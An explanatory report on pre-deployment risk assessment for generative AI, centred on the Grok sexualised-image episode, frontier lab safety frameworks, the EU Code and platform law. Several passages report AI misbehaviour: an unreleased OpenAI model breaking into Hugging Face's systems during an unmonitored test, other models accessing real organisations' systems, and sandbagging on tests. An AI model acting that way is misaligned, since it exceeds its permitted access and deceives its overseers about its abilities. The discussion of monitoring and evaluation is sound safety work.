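# Risk assessment before the release of generative AI, and how to tell poor practice from isolated failure

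## What a pre-deployment risk assessment is, and what happened with Grok

A pre-deployment risk assessment is the documented work of finding, analysing and judging the harms that an AI model or feature could cause, done before people can use it. Generative AI produces text, images or video in response to a typed request, or prompt. The developer usually does the assessment, but Britain's Online Safety Act and the European Union's Digital Services Act also oblige online platforms to assess the risk that illegal content will spread among their users. Part of the work is establishing what could go wrong and how badly, but deciding how much harm is tolerable is a judgement that testing cannot settle.

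Arguments about these assessments tend to start after something has gone wrong. In December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X got Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images. Most of the people shown were women, and some were children. The images appeared publicly on Grok's X account. xAI and X Corp., which runs the network, are sister companies that have belonged to Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026.

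### The model, the product and the feature

A model is the trained system that takes in a prompt and returns an output. A product makes the model available to people, for instance in an app or on a social network, with rules about who can prompt it and who sees the output. A company can add a feature to the product later, sometimes without changing the model.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law, distinguishes Grok's image models from the products that used them. xAI introduced its own image model, Aurora, in December 2024 and replaced it in July 2025 with Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving faces in edited photographs. Three products used Grok Imagine: a chatbot inside X, a standalone app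 and website, and the @Grok account, which X users can address in a public thread. Anything the @Grok account produces in a public thread is public by default, while outsiders see an image from the other two only if the user shares a link. In late December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted.

Testers could have measured how well Grok Imagine handled faces before any product existed. But prompting the model alone would not have shown them where its images would appear, and an image that stays on one person's phone does different harm from the same image posted in reply to the pictured woman's own post. The edit button on X also changed the risk. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), a user only had to hover over a picture, click an icon and type the change, and X did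 not notify the person whose picture it was.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap in many companies' safety frameworks for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). These frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and pay less systematic attention to the setting in which it is released and what that setting allows users to do.

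The law already requires platforms to assess some changes before releasing them. British rules require a platform to update its risk assessment before it makes any significant change to its service (Law Society Gazette, *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe*). Similarly, in the EU, X must send regulators a report on any function with a critical impact on its risk profile before deploying it (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Such laws can still leave gaps. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has said that its investigation covers X but not xAI, because the Online Safety Act limits its power over images that people create with standalone chatbots (MLex, *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*, 2026).

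It is not obvious which release most needed assessment. The new button sent users to Grok's website, but the images that caused the outcry came largely from the @Grok account, which had been able to edit pictures since about April 2025. The Canadian findings link the surge to growing use of the button, whereas *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) dates the surge in interest to a post by Musk on 31 December. An assessment of the button alone could have missed the account's older editing feature.

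### The five stages of risk management

Industries such as aviation and medical devices developed this kind of assessment long before generative AI. Their standards differ in detail, but Ziosi and colleagues identify five stages that they typically share, following the general risk-management standard ISO 31000 and, for safety, ISO/IEC Guide 51.

1. Planning produces a statement of scope and objectives, together with the criteria for how much risk is acceptable.
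2. Identification produces a list of the possible sources of harm, the events and consequences that could follow, and the existing controls, commonly in a document called a risk register.
3. Analysis produces an estimate of the level of each risk, from the severity of the harm and its likelihood.
4. Evaluation produces a decision on whether that level is acceptable under the criteria from the planning stage.
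5. Mitigation produces safeguards, meaning any measures to prevent or limit harmful output, such as refusal training, filters, account limits or monitoring.

Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. After adding safeguards, the developer has to evaluate the residual risk. If it is still too high, the developer either adds more safeguards and evaluates again or holds back the release. If the product is already on the market, the developer may have to recall it.

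When planning a photo-editing tool, for example, a developer would write down that people will upload pictures of others as well as themselves, and that some will ask the tool to remove the clothes. Such a request is a foreseeable misuse, meaning a use the developer did not intend but could reasonably have expected. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not list such misuses systematically. During identification, the developer would add anything that makes the misuse worse, such as a public reply, and its effects on the person shown. The Canadian findings mention reputational and psychological harm, lost work, and sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. Analysis is harder because the likelihood of harm depends both on how often the tool complies with a request to undress someone, which testing can measure, and on how many people will make that request, which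 it cannot.

The criteria come first because a developer who has already seen the results can always find a standard that they meet. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues consider these a poor fit for risks that a model's performance does not reveal by itself, such as risks to fundamental rights. Sexualised pictures of real people seem to be such a case, since the harm depends heavily on whose photograph is used and who sees the result.

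Evaluation also needs a point of comparison. Many AI developers judge marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to a baseline such as a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. If the baseline keeps moving, total risk can climb across the industry without anyone noticing. The choice of baseline matters for Grok because "nudifying" tools existed well before it. Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, acknowledged this to Conger and colleagues. But in his view, the older tools lacked Grok's distribution, ease of use and integration into a large platform. Because those are properties of the product, a comparison of models alone might have found that Grok added little risk.

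Guide 51 also sets an order of preference for mitigation, with inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. Building a photo editor with no way to alter a stranger's picture would rank near the top, a filter on prompts lower, and a warning in the terms of service at the bottom.

### Isolated, systemic, deliberate or unavoidable

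When harmful outputs appear despite all this, the debate about them usually involves four ideas. An isolated failure is a harmful output, or a burst of them, with a specific cause that does not reflect how the developer normally works. A systemic failure arises from the product's ordinary design, safeguards or management, so more harmful outputs can be expected until these change. Deliberate permissiveness is a developer's decision to allow a kind of output that it could have blocked. Limited capability means that the developer had no workable way to prevent the output with the methods known at the time.

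"Isolated" and "systemic" describe how widespread the cause of a failure is, while deliberate permissiveness and limited capability are reasons why nobody prevented the output. If a company ships every new image feature without asking anyone to try to abuse it, harmful outputs will keep coming, so the failure is systemic even though nobody chose to allow them. If a manager at a careful company breaks the usual rules by switching off a filter for one weekend's promotion, the failure is deliberate but isolated. Limited capability can also cause systemic failure, because if no known filter catches a certain kind of coded request, every product built on the model will let it through.

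A developer may also fail to prevent an output that it did not choose but could have stopped. It may have had a workable safeguard and left it out because nobody thought of the misuse, or because it put the launch date first. If most organisations really do not list misuses systematically, such cases are probably common.

The number of images also does not show how widespread the cause is, because one broken filter on a large network can let through a great many in an afternoon.

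### The Grok episode

xAI rolled out the "Edit Image" button on 23 and 24 December 2025, according to the Canadian chronology. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* gives 29 December, but the earlier date fits better because Musk was already promoting image editing on X on 25 December. The companies told the Canadian investigators that they learned of the non-consensual sexual images on 28 December and began investigating that day. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Requests to undress real people then flooded in, and Conger and colleagues estimate that Grok's account posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

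On 2 January, India gave X 72 hours to remove unlawful content, one of several government reactions covered in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026).

X limited Grok's image creation to paying users on 8 January. By the next day, lawmakers and victims were calling the change "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). According to TechSpot, the limit blocked only free users' requests in public replies to the chatbot; image editing stayed available elsewhere on X and in the standalone app.

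On 14 January, X announced that it would no longer let anyone prompt the @Grok account for images of real people in revealing clothing. It also promised to block such images within X in places where they are illegal. The new limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website.

Britain's investigation began on 12 January and was still open in October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). Canada's began on 15 January and ended in June with a finding against both companies. The European Commission announced its own investigation on 26 January.

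The description of the cases as isolated dates from 1 January, when xAI's @Grok account, in a post quoted by CBS News, referred to "isolated cases" of users obtaining images of minors in minimal clothing. It is uncertain how far the post represents the company's position, since the chatbot generates the account's replies and xAI itself was answering reporters with the automated message "Legacy Media Lies". The post also concerned only children, while most of the images showed women. The companies later gave the Canadian investigators a similar but fuller explanation, saying that "adversarial users" had purposely got around the safeguards with innocuous-looking words such as "paint" and "floss".

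Others blamed the product. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) cited a general lack of guardrails, and reported illegal Nazi and ISIS material from the same image generator. In June the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) announced the finding that the tool had launched "without proper safeguards or sufficient consideration of potential privacy harms". The European Commission uses "systemic risks" to mean harms to society, such as the spread of illegal content, which a platform can create through either an isolated failure or a systemic one. Much of the disagreement between the companies and their critics depends on whether a plainly worded request would have failed before users discovered the coded ones.

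The dispute over Grok reflects wider disagreements about what an assessment should contain. Some people want developers to test for dangerous capabilities against risk thresholds, which are limits set before testing that bar release without further safeguards. Others would start with the product and the people it affects, and a third group trusts a staged release more than any test before launch. They also disagree about whether such tests can predict the harm rate, the share of outputs, requests or users for which a defined harm occurs, once millions of people are using a system. When harmful outputs recur, critics tend to see a systemic failure, while the developer sees a series of isolated ones. The two sides then argue about whether better safeguards would have worked without over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because safeguards are too broad, and whether the company chose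 to do without those safeguards. People also disagree about whether the decision should rest with the developer, which knows the system best and profits from its release, or with an outside body that may see only part of the evidence.

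## The view that dangerous capabilities should be tested against limits set in advance

Leading AI laboratories mostly start their risk assessments from what a model can do. If a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, no product built on it can give that help, however badly designed. If the model can, every product built on it needs safeguards that hold up against determined people, and a single failure could be a disaster. Developers cannot wait to learn from a run of such disasters, so they try to measure the ability in the laboratory and decide beforehand how much of it is too much.

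By the time a company gets its test results, it has spent a great deal on the model and has a strong incentive to find the results reassuring. A limit it published a year earlier is harder to dismiss, and outsiders can hold the company to it.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compared policies of this kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Even before the revisions of 2026, it listed twelve developers that had published one, including xAI. The EU took a similar approach in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind its Safety and Security chapter. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, although signing is not conclusive proof.

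The chapter covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act defines as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The term does not refer to systemic failures here, nor does it in the Commission's investigation of X.

### The steps of the EU Code

A signatory must go through the whole process at least once before it puts a model on the market. It begins by identifying risks, and four of them are compulsory for everyone:

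- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, where a model makes such weapons much easier to obtain or use, or makes an attack much worse.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, where a model enables large and sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

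The developer must also draw up its own list of other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

For each risk, the developer then writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. Under the Code, the developer decides how many to write and how detailed to make them. A cyber scenario might describe a criminal group with a certain level of skill, a hospital as its target, and the point in the attack where the model helps. These details later determine whom the testers have to imitate.

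The next step is to gather evidence. Some of it is not specific to the model, such as incident databases, expert interviews and analyses of what rival models can do. The rest comes from model evaluations, which include question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave) and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. Some of the testing must be open-ended so that testers have a chance of finding unexpected behaviour.

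A weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. A model that fails a task at first may succeed with the right tools, better instructions and more computing time. It may also do badly on purpose because it has detected the test, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code therefore requires strong elicitation, which means drawing out the most that a model can do. Testers must be at least as skilled at this as the people who would misuse the model in the scenario, and they must give the model the kinds of tools it will have in planned products. They also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since refusals can hide what a model is able to do. For most risks, the drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for this work.

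The developer uses the evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

The limits are risk tiers. For each of the four compulsory risks, the developer must define measurable tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must also describe in advance which safeguards each tier would require. But the Code does not set the tiers itself, so two signatories could define them quite differently.

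The developer must then add a safety margin because the tests may have missed some of the model's capabilities, the model may improve after the assessment (for instance, when someone connects it to new tools), and people may get around the safeguards. If testers suspect that outsiders could get much more capability from the model than the tests showed, the developer should treat it as having reached a tier even if its scores are somewhat below the threshold.

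The developer may then proceed only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. This rule applies to developing and using a model as well as to selling it. If any of these risks is unacceptable, the developer must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Finally, the developer writes a model report for the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. It must contain:

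- a description of the model, how people are expected to use it, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions that it receives before a user's request);
- the reasons why the risks are acceptable, the safety margins behind that judgement, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether anyone outside influenced the decision;
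- the results of the evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one;
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out;
- the safeguards and their known limitations, together with any reports from outside evaluators.

The conditions under which the judgement would fail are probably the most useful part of the report for anyone who later investigates an incident, because they show what the developer was relying on. If one of these conditions comes true, the developer must update the report.

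A developer need not send the report to the AI Office until the model goes on the market, and one acting in good faith can send an interim version then and the rest up to 15 business days later. The office does not approve the release under this procedure. If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must update the report before releasing the change. A material change in how products use the model is also a reason for an update, but the deadline is only "a reasonable amount of time". This matters for cases like the "Edit Image" button on X, because a new button on top of an unchanged model would seem to need no new model report before launch.

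### Three laboratories' limits in 2026

Three current frameworks show how firmly companies hold themselves to such limits: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Google DeepMind maps the main foreseeable routes by which a model could contribute to severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Because the company does not run a full assessment every day, it sets alert thresholds designed to flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next assessment. It treats the risk from a model as acceptable if the model has reached neither kind of level. A model that has reached a critical level needs safeguards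 and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. An internal governance body must then agree to accept the remaining risk.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. Its framework has three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, even though the Code requires measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks. OpenAI argues that the field is too young, and that monitoring after release works better against influence campaigns than testing before it. The document is a public summary, so the version for the AI Office may contain more.

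OpenAI also keeps an older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. Under this policy, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows that such a limit can have an effect before the evidence is complete. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. It then applied its strictest security requirements to work with the model. It confirmed that Astra met the threshold only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.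 If OpenAI had waited for proof before acting, work on the model could have continued for more than three weeks under weaker protection.

Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed limits. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of its policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The third version, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. It argues that if careful companies stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the newest models.

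Anthropic also partly gives up choosing the test in advance, because it says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its industry recommendations instead require the developer to make "a strong argument" for safety. This seems honest about the state of the science, but it lets the developer judge the strength of the argument after seeing the results, which is the problem that advance limits were meant to solve. Anthropic recognises that developers will differ about what counts as good assessment, and thinks that third parties should eventually decide.

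Its threshold for automated AI research is much more precise. The company will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's own contribution has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

The three companies set similar thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic's lowest threshold covers models that significantly help people with roughly an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's second tier covers models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold covers added harm on a severe scale by people with low to medium resources, compared with a world without generative AI.

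The last two comparisons use a fixed baseline, which avoids the problem Ziosi and colleagues describe, in which every new model looks only slightly worse than the one before. But a company's decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable can still depend on its competitors. Google DeepMind may take into account whether another public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, because its own release would then probably add little risk. When OpenAI updated its framework, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

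This has some merit, because if a dangerous ability is already freely available, one company's restraint may protect nobody. But if every company reasons this way, the first careless release loosens the limit for all of them. That is the same race Anthropic gives as its reason for not binding itself. This kind of limit restrains a company that is ahead of its rivals much more than one that is catching up.

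### Estimating harm as well as capability

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, think that capability limits are too loose even when companies keep to them. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, they argue that a capability is only a source of risk, and that whether it leads to harm depends on who wants to use it, whom they attack and what else has to go right for the attack to succeed. Two capabilities that are tolerable separately may also be dangerous together. The researchers want developers to estimate the harm itself, so that a regulator could limit it, as American aviation rules limit catastrophic failures.

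Their method has six steps. The hospital example below follows them with invented numbers.

1. Choose the scenarios, by combining types of attacker, target and method. Here, criminal groups lock the files of small hospitals and demand money.
2. Break each scenario into four factors, namely the number of attackers, the attempts that each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success depends on every stage of the attack. In the example, the criminals have to get in, spread through the network unnoticed and lock files that the hospital cannot restore.
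3. Estimate the baseline, which is the harm from attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, meaning measurable evidence about the model that bears on the factors. A score on a benchmark of hacking tasks is one.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates into a figure for the total harm.

| | Without AI | With AI |
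|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 40 | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | 25 | 40 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of spreading unnoticed | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that files cannot be restored | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3% | 4.5% |
| Successful attacks per year | 30 | 90 |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected annual damage | $60 million | $180 million |

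In the baseline, there are 1,000 attempts a year, 3% succeed, and each success causes $2 million of harm. With the model's help, there are 2,000 attempts a year and 4.5% succeed. The model therefore adds $120 million of expected harm a year.

No factor in the table rises by more than 60%, but the damage triples because the increases multiply. If the model only made it easier to break in, it would add $30 million in damage. The rest of the increase comes from more groups making more attempts, and a test of hacking skill does not measure how many criminals will take up a tool.

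Murray and colleagues ask experts for a range as well as a most likely value. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws values from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible outcomes. This allows statements such as "there is a 10% chance that the damage will exceed $1 billion a year". Suppose the experts in the hospital example put the chance of getting in with AI anywhere between 20% and 50%. With everything else unchanged, the added harm would be between $60 million and $240 million. If the law set a limit of $200 million, the model would pass at the most likely value but fail at the top of the range, so the law would also have to specify how sure the developer must be that the harm will stay below the limit.

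The data are the weakest point, because few records exist of real harm that anyone can trace directly to AI, and Murray and colleagues therefore have little to check their models against. They mention biological weapons as an exception, since the absence of recent attacks at least puts an upper bound on the baseline. Elsewhere they rely on expert judgement, collected through a structured procedure with a track record in fields such as environmental risk. Few people know both AI and, say, organised cybercrime, so the researchers are also exploring language models as estimators, after comparing their answers with those of human experts. Neither source would reveal an error that all the estimators share. The team has done most of its testing on cyber offence and does not claim that the method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

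Even a poor estimate has some uses. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, the risk model is clearly wrong, whereas a prediction that harm will rise "significantly" is hard to refute. Estimates also help evaluators decide what to test next. In the example, disagreement about one factor changes the added harm fourfold, so measuring that factor better would be more useful than running another general benchmark. But the $120 million is an estimate, not a measurement, and a company that wanted to release the AI model could get a lower figure by choosing more optimistic experts. The Code requires tiers to be based on capabilities and lets companies add estimates of harm if they choose.

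Neither approach provides a rule for adding different risks together. The Code requires the overall risk to be acceptable, but it does not explain how to work that out from the four compulsory risks and any others. A developer might, for example, tolerate a 1% annual chance of catastrophe from each of the four. If a model were exactly at all four limits and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 3.9% a year. But the risks overlap, since a model that is good at hacking is presumably also better at escaping control. Damage from several cyber scenarios can be added up because it is all measured in dollars, but there is no agreed way to convert between dollars, deaths and a manipulated election.

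Harm made up of many small incidents can be missed for a similar reason. The 60 extra hospital attacks together cost $120 million a year, but none is close to the $1 billion per incident in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

### Risks during testing and internal use

Testing can cause harm if the model is capable enough. During a test in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models accessed real organisations' systems during evaluations (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).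 In all these cases the models were working as agents, meaning they carried out tasks by themselves with software tools.

The Hugging Face breach gives some support to the capability view. The public had no access to the model, so an assessment of the product and its users would have had nothing to examine. But the breach also exposes the weakness of this view, because it depends on judging a model's abilities correctly, and OpenAI had not done so. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored some other work with tools.

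Strong elicitation makes the difficulty worse. The testers give the model tools and plenty of computing time, and they may use a version with almost no safeguards. The more thorough the test, the more the model could do if it got out. A developer therefore needs a rough idea of a model's abilities before starting the tests meant to establish them. Smaller checks during training can provide one. The Code requires such checks at points the developer sets in advance, for example after a certain amount of computation. Signatories must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached.

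OpenAI slowed down in response to the breach and its early findings about Astra. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. When it announced this in August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also separated risky work more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring. Automated detectors follow the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems for investigation. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to halt the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which may help explain why a company would prefer to monitor only the models it already believes to be dangerous.

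Existing frameworks cover this period unevenly. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models, so a High model could be tested without them. For misuse risks such as hacking, Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards only before external release. It also requires them for high-risk internal use if a model reaches its levels for automated AI research or for the ability to evade basic oversight. The Code applies its acceptance rule to development and internal use, but requires the full assessment only before a model goes on the market.

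OpenAI has since proposed starting assessment earlier. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company would like this documentation to take the form of full safety cases but regards them as an aspiration for now, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. An assessment that begins shortly before launch would come too late for the first two.

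### Abusive images and the limits of the Code

The main objection to this view is that a model can pass every one of these tests and still produce millions of abusive images. Grok Imagine could undress a stranger because it could keep a face recognisable while changing the rest of a photograph. Any good photo editor can do this, and it takes no skill with weapons or computer networks. It is hard to say at what level such an ability would become dangerous. The harm also differs from the single large disasters that the thresholds describe, because it is spread across many separate images, each of which may hurt one person badly. xAI's place on METR's list suggests that publishing a frontier safety policy does little to prevent this kind of abuse.

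Defenders can reply that the frameworks are narrow on purpose. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to its rules for users and its research on social impacts. Google DeepMind describes its framework as a complement to its other responsibility practices. A team testing a model for bioweapons expertise may well do it better if it is not also responsible for every other harm.

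The Code goes further than this, because the four compulsory risks are only a minimum. When signatories list other risks that their model might pose, they must draw on examples that include child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. A developer that concludes one of these is a systemic risk must analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable. If capability tiers do not suit the risk, the developer may use another kind of limit. For a photo editor, that could be a maximum share of plainly worded requests to undress someone that the tool fulfils in testing.

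However, developers are only required to consider these risks, and can then set them aside. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. "Nudifying" tools existed long before Grok, so a developer could argue that the risk does not qualify. The Code also lists other characteristics that developers should take into account, and several fit the Grok episode well. The harm grows with the number of people the model reaches, can spread faster than anyone can add safeguards, and is difficult to reverse. These characteristics contribute to the judgement, but they cannot make up for a missing link to advanced capabilities. The chapter also covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, which may exclude a model that only makes and edits images.

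The reply therefore shows that the drafters considered abusive images, but not that a signatory would ever have to set a limit for them. The model report must describe how the developer identified its risks, so the AI Office could at least question a decision to leave image abuse out. X has separate duties as a platform under the Digital Services Act. For everything else, protection depends on the companies' other policies, and outsiders cannot tell from a laboratory's capability framework whether those policies set any limit on abusive images.

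## The view that assessment should start from the product and the people it affects

Online-safety regulators, child-protection groups and many social scientists first ask who will be able to use a feature, on whom, and how far the result will spread, and only then consider the model's abilities. A photo editor that is harmless when a couple retouches their wedding pictures becomes a means of abuse if a boy can use it to alter a classmate's photograph and share the result in a reply to her own post.

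Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out an influential academic version of this argument in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They sort evaluations into three layers. The capability layer covers what a system can produce, such as how often a photo editor fulfils a request to undress someone. The human interaction layer covers what people do with the system and how it affects them, including the person in the picture. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, such as whether women stop posting photographs of themselves. Weidinger and colleagues include capability tests, but they argue that context determines whether a capability causes harm. They surveyed existing evaluations and found that most dealt with text and covered only the capability layer.

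This approach depends heavily on predicting how people will behave, which laboratory tests cannot measure. Its supporters prefer a rough estimate of that behavior to leaving it out of the assessment.

### What the law requires of platforms

The EU has written much of this view into law. The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on very large online platforms (those with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU), including X.

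Article 34 obliges these platforms to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their service and its "related systems". It names four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as dignity, privacy and the rights of the child;
- harm to elections, public debate and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and physical and mental well-being.

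The platform must weigh the severity and probability of each risk. It must also examine how its recommendation algorithms, moderation, terms of service, advertising and use of data affect the risk, and how fast content can spread. Sexualised pictures of real people fit every group except the third.

A yearly assessment is too slow for a company that adds features every few weeks. Article 34 therefore also requires platforms to assess critical new functions before deploying them. The Act does not define "critical". A button that lets anyone alter anyone else's picture seems a clear candidate, but the platform makes the first judgement. If it decides that the impact is not critical, regulators will have no separate report to check.

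Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Its examples include redesigning a feature, testing and adapting algorithms, and marking realistic fake images of people. Article 42 requires the platform to send its results and countermeasures to regulators after a yearly independent audit and to publish a version without confidential details. The public may therefore not learn how the platform assessed a new feature's risks until long after its launch.

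Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* suggests that the Commission's case against X may be one of the first major tests of how these duties apply to generative AI built into a platform.

Britain's duty to reassess before a significant change covers far more companies, because the Online Safety Act applies to small services as well as large ones. "Significant" also seems a lower threshold than "critical". But the British assessments concern illegal content and material harmful to children, so a platform need not consider wider effects, such as those on public debate. For an image editor that can undress people, the two laws should require much the same work.

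The EU duty depends on whether Grok is part of X's service, which is in question because a different company developed it. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, argues that Grok may well be a "related system" because the Digital Services Act contains no definition that would exclude it, and users encounter Grok as part of X. CREATe also cites a recital of the AI Act indicating that general-purpose models embedded in a very large platform come under the platform's risk-management duties.

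### What X's reports left out

None of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk, according to a forthcoming study that the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) summarised in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok to see whether X could legitimately have left it out. Grok comes in three variants, and she concludes that it is either part of X's own service or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

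The omission may be excusable in the earliest report, because the Act's duties began to apply to X in August 2023 and SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) dates Grok's deployment on the platform from 2024. The omission is much harder to excuse once Grok was answering users in public threads.

Vergnolle also found that, on protecting minors, the reports focus mostly on age checks and children's access to the platform. But a child who has no account on X may still appear in a family photograph her aunt posts there, and age checks won't protect her from a stranger who edits it.

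One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item", because X judged that its controls were managing the risk. Such a rating describes residual risk, so it depends on the controls working. If a new feature produces images that those controls cannot recognise, the rating is out of date as soon as the feature launches.

### A worked assessment of an image-editing feature

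Suppose a social network plans, as X did, to put a button on every picture that lets any user edit the picture by typing a request. The network already has a chatbot account that edits pictures when someone tags it in a public thread. The assessment has to cover both, since they use the same image model. The example below uses invented numbers and relies only on dangers that a company could have known about in early December 2025, to limit the benefit of hindsight.

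The company first decides that it will not release the feature if any plainly worded request to undress someone succeeds in testing, or if any route lets a user sexualise a picture of a child. It also names the executive who will sign the release decision.

The next step is to list the intended uses, such as removing a passer-by from a holiday photo, restoring an old portrait, translating a sign or making a meme about a politician. One reason to list them is that the safeguards will later have to allow them. The list also shows that few of these uses require changing the clothes of a person in somebody else's picture.

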